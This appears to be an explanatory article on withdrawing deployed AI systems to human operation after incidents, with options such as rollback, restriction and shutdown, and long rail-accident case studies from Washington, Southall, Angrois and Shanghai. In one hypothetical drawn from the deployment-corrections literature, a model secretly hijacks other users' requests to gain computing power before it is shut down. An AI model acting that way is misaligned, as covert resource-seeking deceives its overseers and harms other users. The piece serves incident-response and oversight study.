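# When to withdraw a deployed AI system to human operation after an incident

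## What are the options after an incident?

Withdrawal to human operation means handing an automated system's task to people for days or longer. Operators, the organisations that run such systems, consider it after an incident, which is an event where a deployed system caused or nearly caused harm. Railways and airlines have long faced this choice, and hospitals, banks, public agencies and software companies now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

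After an incident, such as a patient ending up in hospital or money going to the wrong account, engineers may need weeks to find the cause. Work keeps arriving in that time, so the operator has to act early, on a guess about what the fault is. It can keep the system running, change it, give the work to people, or stop the work altogether.

Leaving a suspect system on is sometimes right, because people make errors too. The choice depends on how the system's rate of harmful errors compares with the human baseline, which is the rate people would have doing the same work under the same conditions. An operator that didn't measure this baseline before automating will not have it after an incident.

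### Six options, from mildest to most severe

Suppose a chain of 300 pharmacies uses an AI system to approve repeat prescriptions. The system approves two drugs that are dangerous together, and a patient ends up in hospital. The supplier updated the software three weeks earlier, but nobody knows whether the update caused the error.

The mildest response is to leave the system on and watch it more closely. For example, pharmacists might re-check one in twenty of its approvals every evening. They have to check whether the approvals are correct, since ordinary monitoring shows only whether the system is running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework for financial firms, calls this problem silent degradation. A model that becomes less accurate still answers on time and in the expected format, so every measure of availability looks healthy. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance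 what level of error they will treat as a failure of the service.

A restriction leaves the system on but removes some functions, users, places or kinds of case. The chain could send every patient who takes blood thinners to a pharmacist and let the system handle the rest. A restriction helps only if it removes the work that the fault affects. Switching the system off only in the branch where the incident occurred would achieve little, because all 300 branches run the same software and could fail in the same way. A defect present in every copy of a system is called a shared fault, and it can affect more than one company. Shelby points out that a failure in a widely used model reaches every firm that relies on it at the same time.

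The chain could instead require a pharmacist to approve each action the system proposes before anything leaves the counter. The weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without really checking it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), a hazard analysis of AI coding agents inside the companies that build them, lists this bias among the ways human control can gradually weaken.

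A version rollback replaces the current software or model with an earlier version and keeps the task automated. The pharmacies would go back to the software they ran a month ago, much as OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback can be quicker and cheaper than having a pharmacist approve every prescription, so these options are only roughly in order of severity. A rollback doesn't help if the older version has the same fault.

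The next option is withdrawal to human operation. Pharmacists would read every request themselves, as they did before the system arrived, until the investigation and repair are finished. This requires a fallback, which is a way to continue the work while the automated system is off. Here, that means having enough pharmacists on shift, with access to the records and a procedure they know.

Finally, the chain could stop the service, suspend repeat prescriptions and send patients back to their doctors. This would prevent the system from approving any further dangerous combinations, but some patients would go without medicine they need.

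### Emergency stop and sustained withdrawal

An emergency stop takes seconds. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts all have mechanisms that shut the system down before a failure becomes a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such a stop works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

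In the pharmacy, the first two conditions are easy to meet because somebody notices the problem and somebody has the password. The third depends on how the chain handles the several thousand requests waiting on Tuesday morning without software to read them. By then the emergency stop has become a withdrawal, which can last for years. Washington's Metro took its trains off automatic driving in 2009 and did not fully restore it until June 2025, according to the transit authority's announcement, *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (WMATA, 2025).

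A stop and a withdrawal require different preparation. A stop needs a working switch and a person with the authority to use it. A withdrawal needs staff, training and money for months, as well as restart criteria, which are the conditions that must be met before the operator switches the system on again. Without these criteria, the operator has no agreed point for ending the withdrawal and may bring the system back because the queue has grown too long.

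Neither option undoes what the system has already done. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on retired AI systems, argues that they continue to influence behaviour and decisions after their removal. In the pharmacy's case, patients have medicines at home from three weeks of approved prescriptions, and somebody has to review those prescriptions.

### Automation that does the task and automation that guards it

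Task automation does the work, while protective automation stops whoever is doing the work from making a dangerous error. In cars, the two differ in duration. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international standard for describing self-driving vehicles, excludes emergency braking and electronic stability control from its scope because they intervene for a moment and do not perform the driving task on a sustained basis.

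Railways can build automatic train operation and automatic train protection as separate subsystems. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes both in its report on the 2009 Washington Metro collision. Automatic train operation accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the right place along the platform. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart. Electrical circuits in the track detect which stretches are occupied, and trackside equipment uses this information to send each train its maximum permitted speed. That speed is zero if the train has to stop to keep its distance, and a train that receives no command also defaults to zero.

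Metro trains could therefore run in three ways:

| Mode | Who drives | Speed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The train control system, with a human operator watching | On |
| Manual with speed protection | The human operator | On |
| Manual with protection cut out | The human operator | Off; for use only when faulty equipment rules out the other modes |

Moving from automatic to protected manual driving puts a person at the controls but keeps the same track circuits in use, including any faulty ones. If a circuit fails to detect a standing train, the equipment can still give the train behind it permission to proceed at speed, and the driver will see that wrong permission on the console. Where the line is straight and the view is clear, the driver may see the standing train and brake. Washington's trains ran in this mode after the collision.

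The pharmacy could make the same mistake. If the AI system approved the dangerous pair because the chain's database of drug interactions lacked an entry, pharmacists working by hand would consult the same database and get no warning either. The chain would have fully withdrawn the system without fixing the cause of the incident. An operator in a hurry can also make the opposite mistake and switch off the safeguard when handing the task to people, who then do unfamiliar work with less protection than the machine had.

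### The deployment corrections toolkit

O'Brien and colleagues wrote the early statement of the options for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in September 2023 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for incidents, monitor for them, act, and then recover and review. They call the actions a developer can take on a model after release "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups.

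| Group | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs; shorten the stretch of text the model can work with; reset sessions; limit customers' own further training of the model; train a dangerous ability out of it; limit how far it can act on its own |
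| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower models, cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, sometimes with earlier versions; cut the power; destroy the model; bar its return until an independent review approves it |

Only shutdown takes the model away from everyone. The other groups of options are restrictions, which the developer can combine. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, journalists discover that people are using AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap several months later.

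Another invented case ends in shutdown. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain the computing power it needs. An automatic limit closes access for most customers once more than 3 per cent of responses draw complaints. The security team then works out that something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without further authorisation. A rollback assumes that the old version is safe, so the company declines to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could behave in the same way.

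O'Brien and colleagues argue that emergency shutdown is not a safe default because it can break the applications that customers have built on the model, which in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic loss. The developer also loses revenue and reputation, and may lose ground to less careful competitors. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset these disincentives. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but these were easy cases because not much depended on either system yet. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are deeply integrated into other products.

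The people who use a system can have the same reluctance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who recognise that a system should go offline but leave it running. They may do so because their revenue or an essential service depends on it, or because they have staked their reputations on the project.

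The toolkit covers only models that the developer serves through an interface it controls. Once outsiders hold a copy of the model, the developer has no practical way to enforce a restriction. The toolkit is also written for developers, and it includes human operation only as a fallback for safety-critical customers, after a move to an approved-user list, a rollback to a previous model and a switch to non-AI software. That is reasonable, since a developer can switch off a model but only the customer can replace it with a person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, divides the work similarly. Organisations that use AI disable the affected applications and coordinate with their suppliers, while the suppliers revoke access, restrict agents or return to a known safe version. The agenda still lists playbooks for such incidents as future work.

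*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, looks for documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer some of these. Carlucci and colleagues read the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish and found a named authority for expanding a deployment but none for scaling one back, though they acknowledge that companies may have such a person without saying so.

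*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies press-reported responses to AI incidents into 32 kinds, based on 9,705 entries in three public incident databases. It separates limits on the system itself, such as disabling a feature, from limits on where and how people may use it, such as OpenAI's blocking of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. It also labels a temporary shutdown separately from the restoration that follows. None of the 32 kinds is handing the work back to people, but this may reflect news coverage more than practice, because a company that quietly puts staff back on a task seldom makes the news.

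### When there is no human version to return to

Human operation is an option only if people can do the task. When Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay, it had no team of writers to take over the conversations, and had never had one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users has no such team either, so it can only restrict the chatbot, roll it back or stop it.

Shelby offers a way to classify dependencies on AI before an incident. A dependency is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced path without AI, such as a manual process or fixed rules, and keep disruption within the limit the firm has set. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback and the service would stop without the AI.

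A bank's customer-service assistant is degradable while the bank keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take the calls. A model that monitors payments may be irreducible if the bank has scrapped the rule-based software the model replaced. A system's classification can change without anyone deciding that it should. Managers who see the assistant coping well will be tempted to shrink the contact centre, and the remaining staff lose skills they no longer practise, which is known as skill decay. The plan then still names a human team, but the team is too small or too out of practice to do the work, which Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback. The bank may not find out until it switches the assistant off.

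## What happened when Washington's Metro went back to human drivers?

Few withdrawals to human operation have lasted as long as the one on Washington's Metro, or left such good records. On 22 June 2009 a Red Line train hit the back of another near Fort Totten station, and nine people died. WMATA, the authority that runs the Metro, switched off automatic driving, although a different system had failed. It replaced the failed equipment, brought automatic driving back on one line, gave it up again, and restored it everywhere in 2025.

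### How the system lost a train

The Metro's track is divided into about 3,000 electrically separate stretches, each with its own circuit. A transmitter at one end of a stretch sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end, which passes it to electronics in a nearby control room. As long as the signal is strong enough and carries the right code, it holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the system treats the stretch as empty. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay drops, and the system treats the stretch as occupied.

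Engineers call this design fail-safe because the usual faults, such as a broken cable or a dead transmitter, also stop the signal. An empty track then looks occupied, and trains stop unnecessarily. The dangerous fault is rare and occurs when some signal keeps the relay energized while a train is on the rails, so the track looks empty.

That happened at Fort Totten, where, according to the NTSB, the transmitter's amplifier was producing stray pulses, an effect called parasitic oscillation. The pulses bypassed the rails, travelling through the metal electronics rack and a shared power supply, and reached the receiver in step with the genuine signal. The receiver accepted them, so the relay stayed up.

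The pulses had become strong enough to do this only five days earlier. On 17 June a crew replaced one of the circuit's impedance bonds, which connect the electronics to the rails. To get the circuit working again, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power setting from 30 to 55 per cent. Investigators found that the fault stopped the circuit from detecting trains at 55 per cent, but not at 30 or 60.

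From then on the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. The crew noticed it flickering between occupied and empty, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. The control centre's software also raised alarms, but it was raising about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network and cleared them automatically if no controller responded. Trains still got through because a moving train that lost its speed command began to brake but coasted into the next stretch, where the system detected it again and it carried on.

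### Train 214 and train 112

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was moving slowly towards Fort Totten behind another train. Its driver was operating it by hand, against WMATA's rules. In automatic mode, the six-car train would have stopped at the platform's six-car marker, but he preferred to pull forward to the eight-car marker to be certain that the whole train was inside the station before the doors opened.

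The operator of train 214 entered the faulty circuit at about 25 mph, although the system permitted 45. The circuit did not detect his train and so sent it no speed command, which his console displayed as zero. He assumed the train in front was the reason. At about 25 mph, train 214 could not coast as far as the next circuit, so it stopped entirely inside the 738-foot stretch where the system could not detect it.

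Train 112, following in automatic mode, had also stopped, and its driver had told her passengers that there was a train ahead. After about 39 seconds at zero, its permitted speed returned to 55 mph, and the train accelerated by itself. A curve and a fence hid train 214 from the driver. She pressed the emergency brake before the impact, but the NTSB concluded that she had no time to stop once the other train came fully into view. The control system was still commanding 55 mph when the trains collided. She and eight other people on board died, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

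Manual driving played a part in the collision, because train 214 stopped where the track circuit was failing to detect trains after its driver had approached well below the permitted speed. The NTSB gave this little weight. The circuit was missing both manually and automatically driven trains, and congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much. Still, the case does not support the idea that a person at the controls would have kept train 214 out of danger.

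### What risk did manual driving remove?

After the collision, WMATA switched all its trains to manual mode with speed protection, which still used the same track circuits. Drivers began stopping every train at the eight-car marker.

If the operator had been driving train 112 manually on 22 June, her console would still have changed from zero to 55 mph. Knowing that a train was close ahead, she might have accelerated gently or stayed well below the limit, and either would have given her more room to brake. But she would have had no better view of the track. Manual driving removed the automatic response to a wrong speed command, but how much that helps depends on how cautiously drivers treat a command that is nearly always right. The NTSB cites research showing that people tend to miss the failures of equipment they have learned to trust, which applies to a speed display as much as to an automatic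 throttle.

An attentive driver can prevent a collision if they can see far enough ahead. In June 2005, a circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Both times, the driver of the following train saw the danger and braked, stopping by their own estimates about 50 feet short the first time and 20 feet the second. Both following trains were in automatic mode with a driver supervising, so WMATA already had a person watching the track before it withdrew automatic operation.

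Work on the circuits did more to reduce the danger. WMATA's engineers wrote a test for parasitic oscillation, and technicians applied it to 1,482 circuits between late October and the end of December 2009. They found stray pulses in both the transmitter and receiver on 82 circuits, as at Fort Totten, and on eight the pulses were strong enough to need correction. WMATA also began checking the records of all its circuits twice a day for failures to detect trains. One circuit on the other side of Fort Totten station had been failing to detect trains since December 2007, and crews had changed its bonds several times without fixing the problem. Its records show no more failures after engineers replaced its electronics in August 2009.

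In the first months after the collision, drivers were taking speed commands from many circuits that nobody had yet tested for the fault. Even after the tests, the NTSB considered the remaining pulses an unacceptable risk. In July 2010 it recommended that WMATA permanently remove every module of that generation.

In an Associated Press interview published by ABC News as *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, said the problem at Fort Totten had nothing to do with automatic driving, which WMATA has since restored. He is right about where the fault lay, but automatic driving did carry out the wrong speed command without a human decision, and a cautious driver might not have followed it. Manual driving was a defensible precaution for the weeks in which engineers were still looking for the cause, but it is much harder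 to justify for 15 years.

### Why it lasted until 2025

Repairs explain roughly the first six years of manual driving. WMATA had to rebuild signals on a railway in daily use, and did much of the work at weekends. In September 2014 it announced that computers would soon drive about six Red Line trains a day outside the rush hours, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014). On 13 April 2015 it extended automatic driving to the line's eight-car trains. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA to restore automatic train operation to Red Line* (2015) reported that the five other lines were expected to follow in 2017, after WMATA replaced their track-circuit modules.

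Six-car trains could not return to automatic operation until WMATA changed the software. The old program would have stopped them in the middle of the platform, according to Greater Greater Washington's *Automatic trains will return to the Red Line*, but WMATA now wanted every train to stop at the end. That practice began under manual operation. Passengers disliked it because it worsened crowding at stations with an entrance at only one end, but WMATA kept it.

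The Red Line's return to automatic driving in 2015 did not last. WTOP's *Metro suspends automatic door operations indefinitely* (2019) describes it as a brief attempt a few years earlier, and the reasons it ended are poorly documented. Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015) reports that WMATA justified the return by citing signal upgrades, independent testing and the closure of key NTSB recommendations. The Red Line still had its rebuilt signals when automatic driving stopped again, so the 2009 fault is unlikely to explain why its trains stayed in manual mode for most of the following decade.

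Tuss reported in *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash* that by 2019 WMATA was in no rush to return to automated operation. That summer it tried to bring back a smaller piece of automation, doors that open without the driver, but suspended it indefinitely the same week. Clarke told the Associated Press that the collision had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years.

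The delay caused a problem that became clear only later. When the collision happened, WMATA was still buying a new fleet, the 7000 series, which then entered service under human drivers. According to the March *Minutes* (2026) of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the Metro's safety, the fleet had run little in automatic mode before the full return in 2025. Engineers had to learn how the cars behaved with passengers on board.

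### The return, and the trains that ran past their platforms

The second return to automatic train operation went line by line, as Vantuono reported in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (2025). It began with the Red Line on 15 December 2024, followed by the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 and the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June. Drivers stayed in the cab and still take over in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. WMATA's draft plan, quoted in WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2024), also kept manual driving for rail yards and for trains out of passenger service.

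Between the return of automatic operation in December and April 2025, the Red Line recorded about 220 station overruns, in which a train runs past its stopping place at the platform. The whole network recorded 144 in all of 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. Paul Smith, the commission's director of systems engineering, told its board that the automatic system could not reliably stop trains at fixed points, which was its purpose. The commission opposed any expansion of automatic operation, and Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025) reported that the other lines would have to wait.

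WMATA regarded overruns as a reliability problem. In its view, a train that misses its mark delays passengers, but the protection that keeps trains apart stays on. The commission worried about people working on the track, who may be relying on a train to stop at the station. WMATA's rule against automatic driving around work crews partly addresses that concern, if drivers know where the crews are and switch to manual in time.

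The commission could have ordered the Red Line back to manual driving but did not. Its chief executive, David Mayer, said it wanted to give WMATA "an opportunity to keep working on the issue", according to FOX 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*. It preferred confining automatic driving to one line to withdrawing it a second time. This let engineers keep collecting data from trains in service.

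Some of the overruns involved human error. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reports that drivers could send a train past the platform by pressing a "station stop cancel" button, which overrode the automatic system. The commission had already looked at driver training in February, when an inspector made an unannounced visit to a class, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025).

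The Green and Yellow lines ran smoothly in their first weeks. On 11 June 2025 Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported that the cause of the overruns was still not fully clear. A day later the commission agreed to automatic driving on the last three lines. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) gives the six conditions it attached. WMATA had to:

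- finish a procedure to standardise the antennas on the 7000-series cars;
- disable the station stop cancel button on those cars;
- keep analysing overruns, with an internal committee recording causes and remedies;
- check that staff were following the rules, and report the results regularly;
- give the commission one detailed technical analysis after at least 180 days of automatic driving on all lines;
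- review its training in the light of the overruns, and revise it where necessary.

These required WMATA to study the problem and make two specific repairs. None set a number of overruns at which automatic driving must stop, and they left open what would happen if the overruns continued.

The overruns continued. The WMSC counted 538 from 1 January to 29 October 2025, when trains ran mainly in automatic mode, compared with 111 in the same period of 2024, when people did most of the driving. The difference between the modes may be larger than these counts suggest, because five of the six lines were still in manual mode until late May 2025. But overruns were much more frequent at certain stations and with certain cars, so part of the increase reflects the new fleet's braking and software. A better-prepared return to automatic mode might have avoided that part.

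Repairing the software has been slow. On the night of 5 November 2025, engineers tried a new version on two 7000-series trains. The train carrying the commission's inspector halted on its way into McPherson Square station with an error about the remaining distance, and the driver had to restart the automatic system. On the way back, it stopped at the middle of that station's platform, short of its mark. In March 2026 the WMSC still called overruns a "significant safety concern" and listed braking characteristics, software, track conditions and operational factors among the causes.

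The WMSC's May *Minutes* (2026) record that WMATA was extending a software trial from 32 cars to 64, and that a complete solution, which it was pursuing with the manufacturer Hitachi, would take time. Overruns were the most common kind of safety event that WMATA reported to the commission that April. WMATA's June *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) gave an average of 7.5 overruns a day, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025, when there were 538. WMATA did not state what period its average covers, and WMATA and the commission may count overruns differently, so the figures do not prove a fourfold increase, but they give no sign of improvement.

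Stopping accurately will matter more if WMATA carries out its next plan. In April 2026 its board backed a nearly $1 billion proposal that could let Red Line trains run without a worker in the cab as early as 2033. The plan includes barriers between the platform and the track, and a train that stops in the wrong place may not line up with the openings.

### Time, money and red signals

Passengers gained time. End-to-end trips on the Red Line became eight minutes shorter, Vantuono reported, and WMATA planned savings of about three minutes on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines and one to two on the Green and Yellow. Automatic driving cannot take all the credit, because WMATA was raising its top speeds at the same time, to as much as 75 mph. By June 2026 WMATA was presenting these network-wide results of the return:

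| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average customer trip | 25 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Operating cost per mile in passenger service | $13.25 | $12.38 |

If those figures are right, the return to manual driving added about a minute and a half to each passenger's trip and cost WMATA 87 cents for every mile of service. These amounts are modest for one trip or one mile, but over many years of daily service they add up to a lot of time and money for a precaution that was mostly no longer needed.

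Passing a red signal without permission is more dangerous than missing a platform mark, because the train may enter track that another train is using. WMATA reported no such violations in automatic mode between December 2024 and June 2025, and none from the full return to automatic operation on 15 June 2025 until its update a year later. Comparing this record with manual driving is unfair to the drivers, because they take over in yards, in bad weather and around work crews, where red signals are more frequent or harder to obey.

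Red-signal overruns became more frequent across the system as a whole. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 11 in the first half of 2026 against 12 in all of 2025, which it describes as an increase of about 83 per cent in the monthly rate. WMSC's *W-0429* (2026), a report on a single event, gives 11 for 2025, seven of them in yards and four elsewhere. For the first months of 2026 it gives three in yards and six elsewhere, so the increase was outside the yards.

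If the underlying rate had stayed the same throughout the 18 months, there would be about a one in ten chance of 11 or more of the 23 events falling in the last six months. The rise deserves investigation, but with so few events it could be due to chance.

If WMATA's record for automatic mode is complete, a person was driving in all the 2026 cases. The investigations so far do not establish that drivers' skills had declined after a year of supervising computers. In a case near Huntington station in March 2026, a preliminary contributing factor was that the driver had entered "stop and proceed", a mode for moving slowly without speed commands, without getting permission. An inspector then traced seven other uses of that mode and found one more driver who had not asked. In the Dulles yard in September 2025, a driver braked too gently on a downhill approach and passed the signal by four feet.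 WMATA's own audits found less than 90 per cent compliance with the procedures for trains with a zero speed command.

Drivers were making some of these mistakes long before automatic driving returned. The Federal Transit Administration's *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016), a report on red signals that Metro drivers had passed, has one category for departures and zero speed commands and another for communications. Most Metro drivers were driving by hand all day at the time, so lack of practice is unlikely to have been the cause.

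## What new accidents can human operation bring?

Washington's drivers kept their speed protection when they took over from the computer. In other withdrawals, people lost a safeguard along with the automation and had to rely on a written rule instead. Collisions and derailments in Britain, China, Spain and California show how relying on a rule can fail.

### A train without its warning horn

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured.

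The express had two automatic protection systems, and both were off. The automatic warning system sounds a bell in the cab at a green signal and a horn at a yellow or red one, and it brakes the train if the driver does not press a button to acknowledge the horn. Staff had isolated it in the leading cab because of a fault. Automatic train protection calculates whether the train can still stop in time and brakes if the driver does not. The train had this equipment as part of a trial on the route, but nobody had switched it on for the journey.

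With the warning system switched off, the driver had to rely on watching the signals. The rules of the time let such a train stay in passenger service at normal speed with one person in the cab. The driver missed two caution signals in a row and braked only when he saw the red. A working system would have sounded a horn at the first caution signal and braked the train automatically if he had not responded.

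Missing a signal is an ordinary lapse, which is why the horn exists. A company that takes its human baseline from drivers' records with the horn working will underestimate how often they miss signals without it.

Prosecutors charged the driver and the train company with manslaughter but dropped the charges in July 1999, according to The National Archives. The company pleaded guilty to an offence under health and safety law. The public inquiry made 93 recommendations. Two weeks after its main hearing opened, there was another collision on the same main line, at Ladbroke Grove, which led to a second inquiry into train protection.

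### The curve at Angrois

On 24 July 2013 a train from Madrid to Ferrol derailed while travelling at 179 km/h on a curve with an 80 km/h limit at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela. Eighty people died, according to Spain's official investigation, the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014).

The train had equipment for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which continuously checks a train's speed and brakes the train if it is going too fast. The operator, Renfe, had introduced this type of train on the line on 16 June 2012 and ran it with ETCS for only a week. The software on the trains and the equipment on the track came from different manufacturers and did not work together properly. On one track, trains failed to read the first group of balises, the transmitters between the rails that pass instructions to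 a train, and then covered a fifth of the line without protection from either ETCS or ASFA, the older Spanish system.

Renfe asked on 23 June to go back from ETCS to ASFA, an older safeguard, and Adif, which manages the track, agreed two days later. The decision was reasonable because, on the stretch where ETCS had been failing, ASFA gave drivers more protection than they had had the week before.

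ASFA, however, mainly enforced signals. It could stop a train that ran past a red signal, and on this train it sounded an alarm above about 200 km/h, but at the time it did not enforce permanent speed limits on curves. All the signals on the approach to Angrois were green. The driver had to remember the curve, or read the limit in his timetable, and slow from 200 km/h to 80 without a prompt. The rules did not require an advance warning sign, and the sign that marked the new limit stood 45 metres beyond the start of the curve.

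The driver knew the route and normally began to brake at a signal about 3.6 km before the curve. That evening the train manager telephoned him to ask which track the train could use at a later station, so that a family could get off more easily. The train covered 5.5 km during the 100-second call and passed his braking point 43 seconds into it. He applied the emergency brake about 220 metres before the curve, at 195 km/h.

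People inside both companies had seen parts of this risk. The line's safety case, which sets out why its signalling is safe to use, identified the danger that a driver running under ASFA might exceed a speed limit. The engineers responded that this risk "shall be exported to the driver". In December 2011, the month the line opened, a senior Renfe driver wrote an assessment of the hazard at Angrois. At least nine people in the company knew of it, but the commission found no record that anyone had passed it to the safety committees or to Adif.

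The repair also took longer than the word "interim" suggests. The manufacturer produced new software, and trials up to April 2013 went well, but a train could still occasionally miss a balise. In March 2014, eight months after the derailment, engineers were still studying a solution.

### Would ETCS have prevented the derailment?

The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission concluded that leaving ETCS on would not have prevented the derailment. ETCS coverage towards Santiago ended about 4.2 km before the curve, and after that a train would have been running under ASFA anyway, with permission to travel at 200 km/h.

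The commission did acknowledge that, on leaving ETCS, the driver would have had to press a button to confirm he knew the system was no longer supervising him, and the train would have braked until he did. By the commission's timings, this would have happened about 32 seconds into the telephone call and 75 seconds before the curve, early enough for him to slow down. But eight seconds into the call he had pressed another button, to acknowledge a section of line without electric power, and kept talking, and he could well have done the same again.

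Others blamed the missing system. Railway Technology reports that in 2015 a study for the judicial investigation named the lack of working ETCS as a major contributing factor. Rail Technology Magazine's *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high speed derailment* similarly argues that automatic braking on this section would have been the last safeguard against a distracted driver.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about the decision to switch off ETCS on the trains and another about the decision to end its coverage on the track before the curve. The effect of each decision depended on the other.

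| | ETCS off on the train | ETCS working on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ends 4.2 km before the curve | No automatic check on speed at the curve (what happened) | No automatic check on speed at the curve, but a prompt 75 seconds before it |
| Coverage continues through the curve | No automatic check on speed at the curve | The train brakes before the curve |

Only the last combination would reliably have prevented the accident. The commission was right that reconnecting the equipment on the train would probably have changed little. It also argued that longer coverage would not have helped this train, because the software fault could have kept ETCS off anyway. That would be true if the fault had remained, but coverage through the curve would have given the company a much stronger reason to repair the software quickly, or to slow its trains until the repair was done.

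The commission's independence was also in dispute. Its investigating team included the traffic safety directors of Adif and Renfe, the companies whose decisions were in question. Railway Pro's *Spain* reported that the EU's railway agency found the accident had "not been investigated in an independent manner". The commission (CIAF) replied in its *Comunicado de la Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios* (2016) that the minister had appointed its members as the law required and that all of them had declared their independence in writing. The criticism weakens the commission's judgement about causes more than its measurements, because readers can compare where coverage ended with where the curve began without trusting the commission's motives.

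Bulc (2017), the EU transport commissioner's letter on the accident, confirms that European law did not at the time require this line to have the wider European signalling system that includes ETCS.

The courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the Angrois derailment. In July 2024 a judge sentenced both the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety to 30 months in prison (Railvolution, *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*, 2024). In January 2026 an appeal court acquitted the Adif official (Bustos, *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, 2026), but the driver's conviction stood.

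The older system, ASFA, offered a cheaper safeguard, because it could check a train's speed before a curve once a balise was installed there. By March 2014 Adif had installed warning signs and ASFA balises at 122 places on its network where the speed limit drops sharply. If Renfe and Adif had asked in June 2012 which dangers ASFA did not cover, they could have done the same at Angrois without waiting for the software.

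### Running trains by telephone

In each of the Southall and Angrois accidents, one person missed something that a machine would have caught. When a whole signalling system fails, people have to do its work together, usually by talking to each other.

Shanghai's Metro Line 10 was about a year old in September 2011. Its operator approved construction work at Xintiandi station without cutting the electricity there, and at 1.58 pm on 27 September an electrician damaged the supply, according to Shanghai Daily's *12 Metro officials sanctioned in big crash*. The line lost its signalling. There was supposed to be backup power, but investigators found faults in its installation, Wu (2011) reported in *Negligence, errors cited in subway accident*.

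Staff began sending trains by telephone block, a method in which a station calls the next one and lets a train leave only after staff there confirm that the track between them is empty. About 40 minutes after the power failed, a train ran into another that had stopped between two stations. The collision injured 295 people and killed nobody. The trains were running more slowly than usual (Associated Press, 2011), which probably limited the harm.

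The Shanghai subway's signalling had continuously checked whether each stretch of track was empty. When staff began directing trains by telephone, they had to check this themselves. The city's work safety authority found that dispatchers had issued several wrong orders, according to Inquirer News' *China says negligence caused Shanghai subway crash* (2011). The investigators said the controller ordered the switch to telephone before locating every train on the affected stretch, and station staff then accepted a train without making sure the track was clear. Either could have caught the other's mistake, but each appears to have taken the other's agreement as confirmation that the track was clear.

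In Shanghai Daily's *Human error blamed for Metro crash*, the metro operator explained that the staff on duty had not strictly followed the rules. That was true, but following them was difficult. Staff had to begin with the hardest step, finding every train, when the equipment that normally shows train positions had just failed and trains full of passengers were waiting in tunnels. A controller who normally supervises a working system had to work out where the trains were from telephone calls, under pressure to get them moving. A safer rule would have kept every train where it was until two people had separately confirmed a list of positions.

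Spoken confirmation can also be wrong, even when only a few people are involved. On the morning of 1 January 2024, the equipment that sets the route at a junction near Orinda failed on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. The control centre told a train operator to get out and align the track by hand. ABC7 News' *BART releases details on what led to train derailment, fire* describes how the operator confirmed to the control centre that the route was straight, then drove on in manual mode. The train instead began crossing to the opposite track.

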